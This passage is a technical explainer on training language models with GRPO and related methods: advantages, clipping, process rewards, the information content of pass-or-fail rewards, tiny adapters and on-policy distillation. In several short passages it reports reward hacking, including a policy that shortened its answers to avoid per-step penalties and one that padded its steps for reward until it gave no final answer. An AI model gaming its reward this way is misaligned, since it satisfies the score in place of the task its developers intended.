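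Every token in an attempt then gets that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of each token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for each token in the six failed ones.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that including an attempt's own score in the group mean used as its baseline is harmless, although it seems to break the condition above. Subtracting the mean of all eight scores gives exactly 7/8 of what subtracting the mean of the other seven would give, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

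If all eight attempts get the same score, whether all are right or all are wrong, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

Bay and Yearick also work out the size of the update for 0/1 rewards. Let $\bar{g}_+$ be the average log-probability gradient of the correct attempts, $\bar{g}_-$ that of the failures, and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation. Averaging the eight contributions gives

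$$\text{update} = \sigma\,(\bar{g}_+ - \bar{g}_-)$$

GRPO's update is proportional to $\sigma$ because subtracting the mean gives an update proportional to $\sigma^2$, and dividing by $\sigma$ removes one factor of $\sigma$. The multiplier $\sigma$ is 0.33 when one attempt in eight is correct, 0.43 for two, and 0.5, its maximum, for four.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

The full objective adds two restraints, a clip and a KL penalty. Token $t$ of attempt $i$ contributes

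$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\; \hat{A}_i\,\tilde{\rho}_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}_{i,t}$$

GRPO adds up these contributions within each attempt, multiplies the sum by $1/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the attempt's length in tokens, and then averages over the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated the attempt. The clipped ratio $\tilde{\rho}_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ limited to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Generating text is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts. At the first update, every ratio is 1. After that, the batch is slightly off-policy because the policy has changed, and the ratio corrects for this.

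The clip limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it. Once its probability passes 0.36, the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the token's gradient becomes zero. For a token in a failed attempt with the same starting probability, the gradient becomes zero below 0.24. But if updates on other tokens have raised that token's probability to 0.40, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient still lowers the probability. A developer who makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, never triggers the clip.

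As in anchored SFT, the KL term penalizes distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it was at the start of RL. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance at each token as

$$\text{KL}_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where both probabilities are for the sampled token. If the two models agree, this is zero. If the reference gives the token 0.3 and the policy has raised it to 0.6, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04. When $\beta$ is above zero, a group with equal scores does produce an update, but only a pull back toward the reference model.

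*DeepSeekMath* particularly needed the penalty because its rewards came from a trained reward model, and a policy that drifts far enough can find answers that the model overrates. With a verifier there is less to exploit, and many developers drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) both omit it to encourage exploration. Dropping it also saves the memory the reference model would occupy.

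### Good steps in failed attempts

Suppose five of the eight attempts correctly work out 17 × 6 as 102. Two of them go on to reach 98, and three get the subtraction wrong. The remaining three attempts write 112 instead of 102 and also fail. In the three attempts that fail at the subtraction, "102" gets an advantage of −0.58, although the step was right. *TACO* (2026) describes the same problem in models that use tools, where training penalizes a correct first call if a later call leads to a wrong answer. The reverse happens in successful attempts. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that their preamble and filler get as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem.

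Much of this misplaced credit cancels out across the group. The advantages on "102" add up to 2 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +1.73, and those on "112" add up to −1.73. So this group raises "102" at the expense of "112", even though most of the attempts containing "102" failed. In other groups, the misplaced credit will by chance cancel less well. Using one number per attempt therefore mainly adds noise, which more attempts can average out. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the source of this noise explicit by treating an attempt's advantage as the sum of its tokens' separate contributions. Each token's update then contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, which can be much larger in a long attempt.

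GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same number, so training may not need all of them. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored whole attempts but updated the policy on a random subset of tokens, giving each selected token extra weight to keep the expected gradient the same. Using about half the tokens, they matched full GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. A version that keeps only the opening of each attempt, cut at a random length, also reduced forward and backward pass time by 29% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

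### Process rewards

The direct remedy is a *process reward*, a separate score for each step, usually given by a judge of individual steps called a process reward model. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tried, GRPO normalizes all the step scores in a group together, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and every later one. If an attempt ends with a correct multiplication and then a faulty subtraction, with normalized scores of +0.8 and −1.2, the multiplication's tokens get −0.4 and the subtraction's tokens get −1.2. Training still makes the correct step less likely, but its tokens have only a third of the weight of the faulty step's. On two mathematics benchmarks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better when trained with step scores than with a single score per attempt.

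DeepSeek nevertheless dropped process rewards for its reasoning model R1, and its 2025 report lists them among the approaches that failed. The report gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since models label steps unreliably and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the pipeline.

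Independent evidence supports the last two. *DeepSeekMath* mentions that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of step labels by trained annotators, are wrong. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), on medical reasoning, reports that when a method subtracted a fixed penalty for each failed step, the policy shortened its answers to an average of 1.4 steps, which left fewer steps that could be penalized.

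One can also estimate the value of a step without a judge. In the group above, 25% of all attempts succeeded. Among those that wrote "102", 40% succeeded, so that step raised the chance of success by 15 points. None of those that wrote "112" succeeded, so that step lowered it by 25 points. VinePPO, one of several methods that *Know When to Stop* (2026) reviews, estimates values by generating new continuations from intermediate points and checking how many succeed. This requires no scoring beyond the verifier's, but generating the extra continuations takes a lot of compute.

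Estimating a separate advantage for each token helps only if the estimates are good. PPO does this with a value model, but Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that PPO had lower average accuracy than GRPO on both models they trained (52.5% against 56.3%, and 26.9% against 28.4%).

### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

Several variants change details of the GRPO objective, such as the factor $1/|y_i|$, which averages over the tokens of each attempt. The policy gradient has no such factor, because the log-probability of an answer is a plain sum over its tokens. The factor makes the push on each token depend on the length of the attempt. With an advantage of −0.58, each token in a failed attempt of 100 tokens gets a push of −0.0058, and each token in one of 1,000 gets −0.00058. Long failures are therefore penalized less per token, and among correct attempts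 the short ones get the strongest push per token. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes the factor. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight.

Answers also grow longer during RL for reasons other than this bias. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), the policy's answers lengthened even with DAPO's averaging. After training on prompts of mixed difficulty, 8.7% of test answers hit the 4,352-token limit, up from 4.3% before training.

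Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. With the division, a prompt with one correct attempt in eight has a multiplier of 0.33, about two thirds of the 0.5 for an evenly split prompt. Without it, the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25, so the harder prompt counts for less than half as much. When Bay and Yearick applied the two formulas to the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, very easy and very hard problems contributed 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it.

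Researchers call this a difficulty bias, but it may be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled, though each simulated prompt was only a success probability.

DAPO's *dynamic sampling* discards every group whose scores are all equal and samples more prompts to replace them. Those groups contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so replacing them keeps the number of useful groups in each batch steady, though it requires more sampling. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28. The limit is proportional, so at 1.2 a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A higher limit lets rare tokens gain slightly more probability, and *AgentMath* adopts it for this reason.

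GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole attempt, their geometric mean. Suppose one token in a 40-token attempt has tripled in probability and the rest haven't changed. If the attempt was correct, GRPO clips that token and leaves the other 39 alone. GSPO gets a ratio of $3^{1/40} \approx 1.03$ and clips either the whole attempt or none of it. Averaging keeps the ratio close to 1, so the clipping range has to be much narrower than GRPO's. The paper that introduced GSPO set it below 0.1%, so GSPO would clip the whole attempt in this example.

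Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, favor this kind of ratio, arguing that single-token ratios are noisy and don't reflect how the probability of the whole answer has changed. Their variant uses the same geometric mean and improved average accuracy on mathematics by about 2% over GRPO. They made eight updates per batch, so the ratios could move away from 1. With a single update per batch, all the ratios are 1 and the choice of ratio makes no difference.

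The name "GRPO" does not fully specify an update rule, because papers from 2026 combine these parts in different ways. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) keeps the original averaging and the division by the standard deviation but drops the KL penalty. Chaudhry also drops the penalty and keeps the division, but uses DAPO's averaging. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a recommendation model, gives failed attempts less weight to keep training stable.

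### GRPO against filtering fresh attempts

Filtered SFT on the policy's own fresh attempts, also known as rejection sampling, uses the same verifier as GRPO and is much simpler. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with fresh attempts and 0/1 rewards, the expected updates of the two methods point in the same direction for any one prompt.

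The reason is the fact that makes baselines harmless. Averaged over all of the policy's attempts, the log-probability gradient is zero. If the pass rate is $p$, then in expectation

$$p\,\bar{g}_+ + (1-p)\,\bar{g}_- = 0$$

so the average gradient of the failures points exactly opposite to that of the correct attempts. Pushing failures down therefore moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as pushing correct attempts up. Each method's expected update is the gradient of the pass rate times a factor that depends on $p$. With large groups, the factors are:

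| Method | Factor | p = 5% | p = 25% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, averaged within each prompt | $1/p$ | 20 | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

REINFORCE maximizes the pass rate $p$, filtering maximizes $\log p$, and GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. All three quantities increase with the pass rate, so with one prompt the methods have the same goal. When many prompts share the same weights, the factors that multiply each prompt's pass-rate gradient determine which prompts have the most influence. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one set of factors over another.

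The second row applies when the developer averages the correct attempts for each prompt separately. If the developer instead pools the correct attempts from all prompts and weights them equally, a prompt that the policy rarely solves contributes few examples, so the factor is the same for every prompt, as with REINFORCE.

This equivalence is for the average update at a single step. The methods could still differ in practice because of noise, clipping and repeated updates from the same batch. Xiong and colleagues compared the methods using four attempts per prompt. RAFT is their plain version of rejection sampling, and RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratios and clipping. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without prompts whose attempts were all correct or all wrong.

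| Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models without training on failed attempts. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ policy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, had fallen much further than GRPO's. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results.

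A likely cause of the lost variety is that filtering keeps training on prompts the policy has already mastered. When all four attempts are correct, GRPO makes no update, while filtering trains the policy to copy all four. On average this should change nothing, but each batch makes the solutions that the policy happened to sample more likely, and over many batches the others can disappear.

Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead over REINFORCE mainly to the fact that GRPO ignores prompts on which every attempt failed. Their REINFORCE gives failures a reward of −1 and uses no baseline, so these prompts only lower the probability of the sampled attempts. Removing them gave the largest gain in the ablation. But subtracting the group mean also stops these prompts from contributing to the update, since every advantage becomes zero, and REINFORCE with the mean subtracted earned no more reward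 than plain REINFORCE. That result doesn't fit their explanation well. Removing the prompts may help partly because the batch is then averaged over only the remaining prompts, which get larger steps.

*DeepSeekMath* had earlier found that GRPO clearly outperformed filtering fresh attempts. But in that comparison, GRPO used scores from a reward model while filtering used a correctness rule, so the difference may come from the scores rather than the algorithm.

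Chaudhry's experiment shows that fresh attempts matter. The task was to apply a series of filters and transformations to a range of integers and report a count, sum or median. Filtered SFT trained on attempts that the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, generated once at the start, while GRPO sampled new attempts at each of its 300 steps. On 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%. Filtered SFT left it at 66.9%, even though Chaudhry tuned the settings only for filtered SFT. Resampling from the current policy, for three rounds in total, brought filtered SFT up to 70.1%. The remaining gap of 7.7 points reflects both GRPO's learning from failures and its more frequent resampling, so it doesn't show how much the failures contribute.

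The experiment does count against the idea that GRPO does better only because it chooses better prompts. The 73 prompts were the ones GRPO learns from, those whose outcomes varied. Filtering scored 2.7 points lower with these prompts than with the full set of 100. GRPO also doesn't work with just any reward. In a single run with random rewards, its accuracy fell to 47.7%.

How the prompts were weighted may explain part of the gap. GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems, where the base model scored 29.0%, the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 40.7% to 58.0%. Chaudhry pooled the correct attempts, so the 34 hard prompts among the 100 mixed ones supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers. Averaging within each prompt would have given the hard ones far more weight without changing the sampling.

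The best evidence that learning from failures helps comes from *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code. A GRPO variant that learned from failures but was only partly on-policy beat fully on-policy RAFT at every size. The advantage was larger than Xiong and colleagues found in mathematics, where GRPO and RAFT++ nearly tied. One difference is that *Aletheia* used RAFT, which lacks the ratios and clipping of RAFT++. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, those additions added 3.8 points on the Qwen model, while RAFT++ and GRPO differed by only 0.2 points.

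## How much a model can learn from one number per attempt

A verifier returns a single 1 or 0 no matter how long the attempt is, which limits how much a model can learn from the score. A score with two possible values contains at most one *bit* of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

A worked solution usually contains more information than a single reward. An outcome to which the model gave probability $p$ provides $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the SFT loss already measures information, though in different units. The 40-token solution to "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" had a probability of about 1.6 in 10,000, so it provides 12.6 bits. The token "102" alone accounts for 6.6 of them. According to Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 post *LoRA Without Regret*, typical training text contains about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token solution would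 contain about 1,000 bits. Memorizing the text word for word would require all of them, but learning the skill behind it should take fewer.

The post also gives a short proof of the limit on RL. Suppose the reward function $R$ is unknown, and ask how much one update reveals about it. The REINFORCE update $G$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability multiplied by the advantage. The policy wrote the attempt before anyone scored it, so the gradient reveals nothing about $R$ that earlier training had not already revealed. Only the advantage does, and therefore

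$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \;\leq\; H(\text{advantage}) \;\leq\; \log_2 B$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), $H$ is the entropy (the average information in a quantity), and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. With a pass-or-fail score, $B$ is 2 and the limit is one bit. GRPO's advantages also depend on the other scores in the group, but eight attempts produce only eight pass-or-fail scores, so they provide at most eight bits. The proof covers only policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict how its environment responds could get more information from the same attempt.

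A one-bit reward provides less information per token as attempts get longer. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL gets less than 0.0001 bits per token from attempts of 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token from agent tasks that take a million. Its estimate for pretraining is about 3 bits per token. These are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either source. A graded score raises the limit for RL. A mark from 0 to 10 can provide up to 3.5 bits because it has eleven possible values, but a judge that nearly always gives 7 or 8 provides about one.

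### Why the policy must already succeed sometimes

A pass-or-fail score reaches its one-bit limit only when the two outcomes are equally likely. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, the average information in the score is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table compares this with the information in a correct one-token answer that the model gives with probability $p$. The last column gives the share, $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, of groups of eight attempts that all get the same score. These groups produce no policy-gradient update.

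| Pass rate | Bits in the score | Bits in the correct answer | Groups of eight with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 99.2% |

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information, as much as seeing the answer. But 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure provides only 0.014 bits because failure was expected. The average attempt therefore provides little information when passes are rare, whereas with SFT, the model learns more from seeing an answer it was less likely to give.

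The few updates that occur at low pass rates are also erratic. At a pass rate of 0.001, about one group in 125 contains a correct attempt. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces everything in it, including whatever was there by accident. If the policy never succeeds, the score has zero entropy and, as Thinking Machines Lab points out, the policy learns nothing.

RL with a verifier therefore needs a policy that already solves the prompt some of the time. Developers can raise the pass rate by pretraining or SFT on similar material or by choosing easier prompts, or they can sample more attempts per prompt. At a pass rate of 1%, the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward falls from 92% with 8 attempts to 53% with 64, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, but sampling takes eight times as much compute.

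A prompt that the policy solves 99% of the time provides as little information as one it solves 1% of the time, so the last step to near-perfect reliability takes many attempts. The table applies to individual prompts, not benchmark averages. If a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 50%, but its scores contain no information.

### Small adapters

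If RL teaches so few bits, training only a few parameters should be enough. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin trainable matrices. The *rank* is the number of columns in $B$ and sets the number of trainable parameters. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million trainable parameters.

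The RL run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its scores contained at most 320,000 bits. A neural network can store about two bits per parameter, so even the rank-1 adapter had more than enough capacity. With the learning rate tuned for each, the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, both on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In SFT, low-rank adapters kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, as if they had run out of capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the post, reports that rank 1 also matched full training in an RL run on a 3-billion-parameter model. It recommends ranks of 1 to 32 for RL and 256 for SFT.

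These results fit the information limit, but they would also fit a simpler account in which RL on mathematics needs only a small change to the weights, however much information the reward contains. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report, tried to tell the two apart. He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with GRPO and changed only the reward, which was either one score per attempt, one per reasoning step, or one per token from a teacher model. If information determined the size of adapter needed, the per-token reward should have needed a higher rank. It did not:

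| Reward | Accuracy with rank 1 | Accuracy with all weights |
|---|---|---|
| One score per attempt | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One score per step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The runs lasted only 100 steps of 16 attempts each, which may have been too short to use the full capacity of even a rank-1 adapter, and there were only 100 test problems. Still, a tiny adapter was also enough when the reward was dense, so the success of a tiny adapter is weaker evidence that the reward contained little information.

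### Relevant bits

RL often works within a few hundred steps, even though the reward provides so few bits per attempt. One explanation is that those bits are more useful than the bits in a demonstration. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the information in a demonstration concerns things that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as word choice and layout. SFT can't distinguish these from the steps that matter, so the model has to learn all of them. Attempts in RL also contain incidental details, but the useful information is in the scores, and training consistently reinforces only the features that correlate with a high score.

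In the group of eight from the previous section, for example, two attempts were correct, with advantages of +1.73 each, and six failed, with −0.58 each. Suppose four attempts began with "Let's" and four with "First", and each opening led to one correct attempt. The advantages on "Let's" then add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, and so do those on "First". The token "102" got a total of +1.73. Here, one group's scores are enough to distinguish the step that mattered from irrelevant wording. In practice, one opening will sometimes do better by luck, but the luck averages out over many groups, while the advantage of writing "102" persists.

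Each time a model is fine-tuned on a solution that begins with "First", SFT raises the probability of "First". A large and varied set of demonstrations would include other openings, but the model would then have to learn how often each one occurs, which uses capacity without improving its arithmetic.

A few bits can therefore be enough when the policy is already close to doing the task, but the limit still applies. Learning a language from scratch, or a large body of facts, takes many relevant bits, and one score per attempt could not supply them in any reasonable number of attempts.

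### Training 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues tested their argument by making the trainable part of the model extremely small. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has millions of parameters, so they developed TinyLoRA, which adds a change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \cdots + v_u P_u)\,V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$ and contain its strongest directions. The $P_i$ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$, which many weight matrices can share. With enough sharing, a single trained number can determine the whole update.

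They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, once by GRPO with an exact-match verifier and once by SFT on worked solutions:

| Parameters trained | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold 208 bits. The GRPO run scored about 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts each, three passes), so its rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, of which the parameters could store at most 208. The SFT run had the same 208 bits, but it was trained to predict the text of the solutions, most of which is wording. SFT worked best with a million parameters or more.

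It is uncertain how much the model improved, because a later table in the paper, which takes its baselines from earlier work, lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. If 88.2% is the fair baseline, GRPO with 13 parameters gained about three points, and both SFT runs made the model worse. GRPO beats SFT with either baseline. The results on harder problems are more convincing than the GSM8K gain. Training on MATH with 13 parameters raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 parameters raised it to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues did not run SFT on these benchmarks for comparison.

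The GSM8K comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the training text. GRPO trained on the policy's own attempts, while SFT trained on solutions from elsewhere, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Xiong and colleagues found that training on filtered fresh attempts nearly matches GRPO, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the source of the text.

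Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and they barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, while the Qwen model of the same size reached 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, part of GRPO's effect was to bring out answers or methods that the model had already learned.

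An update of 26 bytes cannot hold a method for solving word problems, so in every model in the experiment it must be selecting among behaviors that the frozen weights already support. Morris and colleagues suggest that one such behavior is writing longer solutions. Small updates also helped large models more than small ones, which would make sense if large models have more behaviors to select from. All of these results are on mathematics, where pretraining supplies a lot of relevant material, so 13 parameters might achieve much less in a subject the model knows poorly.

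### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* separates the density of the signal from the source of the text, because it trains on the policy's own attempts, as GRPO does, but gets a score for every token. The scores come from a *teacher*, usually a stronger model. The teacher does not write anything. It reads the attempt and reports the probability it would have given each token, and the score for a token is

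$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose that after "17 × 6 =", the policy writes "112" with probability 0.6 and "102" with probability 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. Writing "112" scores log(0.02/0.6) = −3.4, and writing "102" scores log(0.98/0.4) = +0.9. On average the policy gets −1.7, and the average is zero only when its probabilities match the teacher's. (The negative of this average is the *reverse KL divergence* between the two models.)

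If the policy then continues from "112" to "108", the teacher gives that continuation a high probability too, because 112 − 4 is 108. The mistake is therefore penalized, but the steps that follow from it are not. GRPO would have penalized every token of the attempt equally. Thinking Machines Lab reports this pattern in a real example, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalized the phrases that began to treat the question as pure arithmetic, but not the wrong final answer.

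The same post provides the cleanest measurement of what denser feedback adds. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Both runs trained the model on its own text and led to the same behavior, but RL took 70 steps and distillation took fewer than ten. Distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute in total because it needed fewer steps and also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

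This measures what it takes to pass on a skill that RL has already found. The saving does not count the training needed to produce the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab draws the same distinction, describing RL as mostly a search for good strategies and distillation as a shortcut once those strategies are found. A score of 1 or 0 can also reward an answer better than any teacher would give, while distillation aims only to match the teacher.

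The comparison between SFT and on-policy distillation, which both give a dense signal but train on text from different sources, is less well controlled. SFT on 400,000 solutions by another model brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on the 2024 AIME competition. From there, on-policy distillation reached 70% in about 150 steps. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that matching this with more SFT would have taken 9 times as much compute if the solutions already existed, and about 30 times as much if a teacher had to write them. But that estimate extrapolates the SFT curve from 400,000 to 2 million examples, and different models wrote the SFT solutions and scored the distillation attempts.

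In the Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines Lab cites, RL raised AIME accuracy from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from a similar starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These figures also exclude the compute used for the teacher.

The teacher's scores can shift probability only among tokens that the policy produces, so distillation on the policy's own text doesn't help if the policy rarely writes anything worth scoring. For the same reason, distillation, like RL, is poor at introducing facts the model has never seen. When Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, it first trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of the documents and chat data. This raised accuracy on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B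 then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

### When a dense signal fails

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that distilling from a stronger teacher does not always improve a policy. They distilled two teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The first teacher was a copy of the policy after further RL, and distillation closed more than 80% of the gap between the policy and this teacher. The second was a 7-billion-parameter model from the policy's family that scored slightly higher than the first teacher on the benchmarks, but distilling from it did not improve the policy at all.

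Li and colleagues averaged each teacher's scores over whole attempts and found that a correct attempt outscored an incorrect one 73% of the time for the teacher that worked and 75% for the one that didn't, so a lack of information about which attempts were right doesn't explain the failure. They suspect that the larger teacher's scores push the weights in different directions at different tokens and that these updates largely cancel, though they haven't tested this directly. Comparing the policy with the teacher on the 16 or 64 most likely tokens at each position provides more information per token, but it did only about as well as scoring the one token the policy had written.

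Distillation was more likely to succeed when the two models favored the same tokens to begin with and the teacher had learned something that the policy's own training had not covered. A teacher that scores higher can still make the policy worse. When Li and colleagues distilled the 7-billion-parameter model into the RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter one, the policy lost its gains from RL and fell to about its level before RL, just as it did when the teacher was its own earlier version. When the models' token choices differed too much, SFT on the teacher's solutions before distillation brought them closer and improved the final result.

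Dense scores also become less reliable as attempts get longer, which is a serious limitation because one score per attempt is most wasteful when attempts are long. Li and colleagues got the best results when they limited attempts to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 the instability began at the end of the attempts and spread backward. In a separate test, they cut long attempts off at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuations were 37 points more accurate than the policy's own after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since less of the answer remains undecided late in an attempt. But it also fits their explanation that the policy's text has by then become too different from what the teacher was trained on.

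Gernitis's runs are further evidence that more frequent feedback does not necessarily teach a model more. Starting from 37.5% accuracy, the policy averaged about 52% with one correctness score per attempt and 43% with a teacher's score for every token. The teacher's solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens, but training cut attempts off at 1,536, so the policy was learning to imitate solutions that were too long for it to finish. When a judge that wasn't given the correct answer rewarded each step, accuracy reached 48%, then fell to zero as the policy learned to collect more reward by writing more steps, until it no longer gave a final answer.

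### A model as its own teacher

*Self-distillation* needs no stronger teacher, because the model scores its own attempts with the help of extra information. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the policy first makes an attempt and is told whether it succeeded. It then writes a short reflection on what went wrong or right, typically two to five bullet points. The teacher is the same model with the reflection placed before the prompt. The policy makes new attempts without the reflection, and the teacher scores each token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. For the arithmetic prompt, a reflection such as "17 × 6 is 102, not 112" would make the teacher give "112" a low probability, and training would lower the policy's probability of "112" too.

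Liu and colleagues report 73.3% on the 2024 AIME with a Qwen3-8B model. By their accounting, training used about 3.8 times less compute than GRPO, including the compute for writing the reflections, and 8% of the compute of scaled-up SFT. They also report better results than on-policy distillation from a 72-billion-parameter teacher, which is plausible because Li and colleagues often saw larger teachers fail.

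They describe self-distillation as turning a fixed number of bits per attempt into a number that grows with the attempt's length. If bits are measured as in Thinking Machines Lab's proof, that cannot be right when the only feedback is pass or fail. The model writes the reflection from the prompt, its attempt and the outcome, so the reflection contains no more information about the reward function than the outcome did. The extra signal has to come from what the model already knows. A model that learns its answer was wrong can often work out which step caused the error, and GRPO doesn't use that ability. But if the model picks the wrong step, self-distillation trains that mistake into the policy token by token.

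## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on the same tasks

Developers who run SFT and then RL usually compare the final model with the base model, which doesn't show how much each stage contributed. Sagtani and Garg (2026) measured the stages separately in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They built gpu-train-debug, a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses faults in neural network training jobs. Each task contains a faulty configuration, performance summaries and log excerpts. The model has to name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A fixed program checks each part of the answer and gives partial credit, for a score between 0 and 1.

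Sagtani and Garg trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,200 of the tasks. SFT made two passes through the correct answers, which came from the program that generated the tasks. GRPO ran for 60 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight attempts per prompt.

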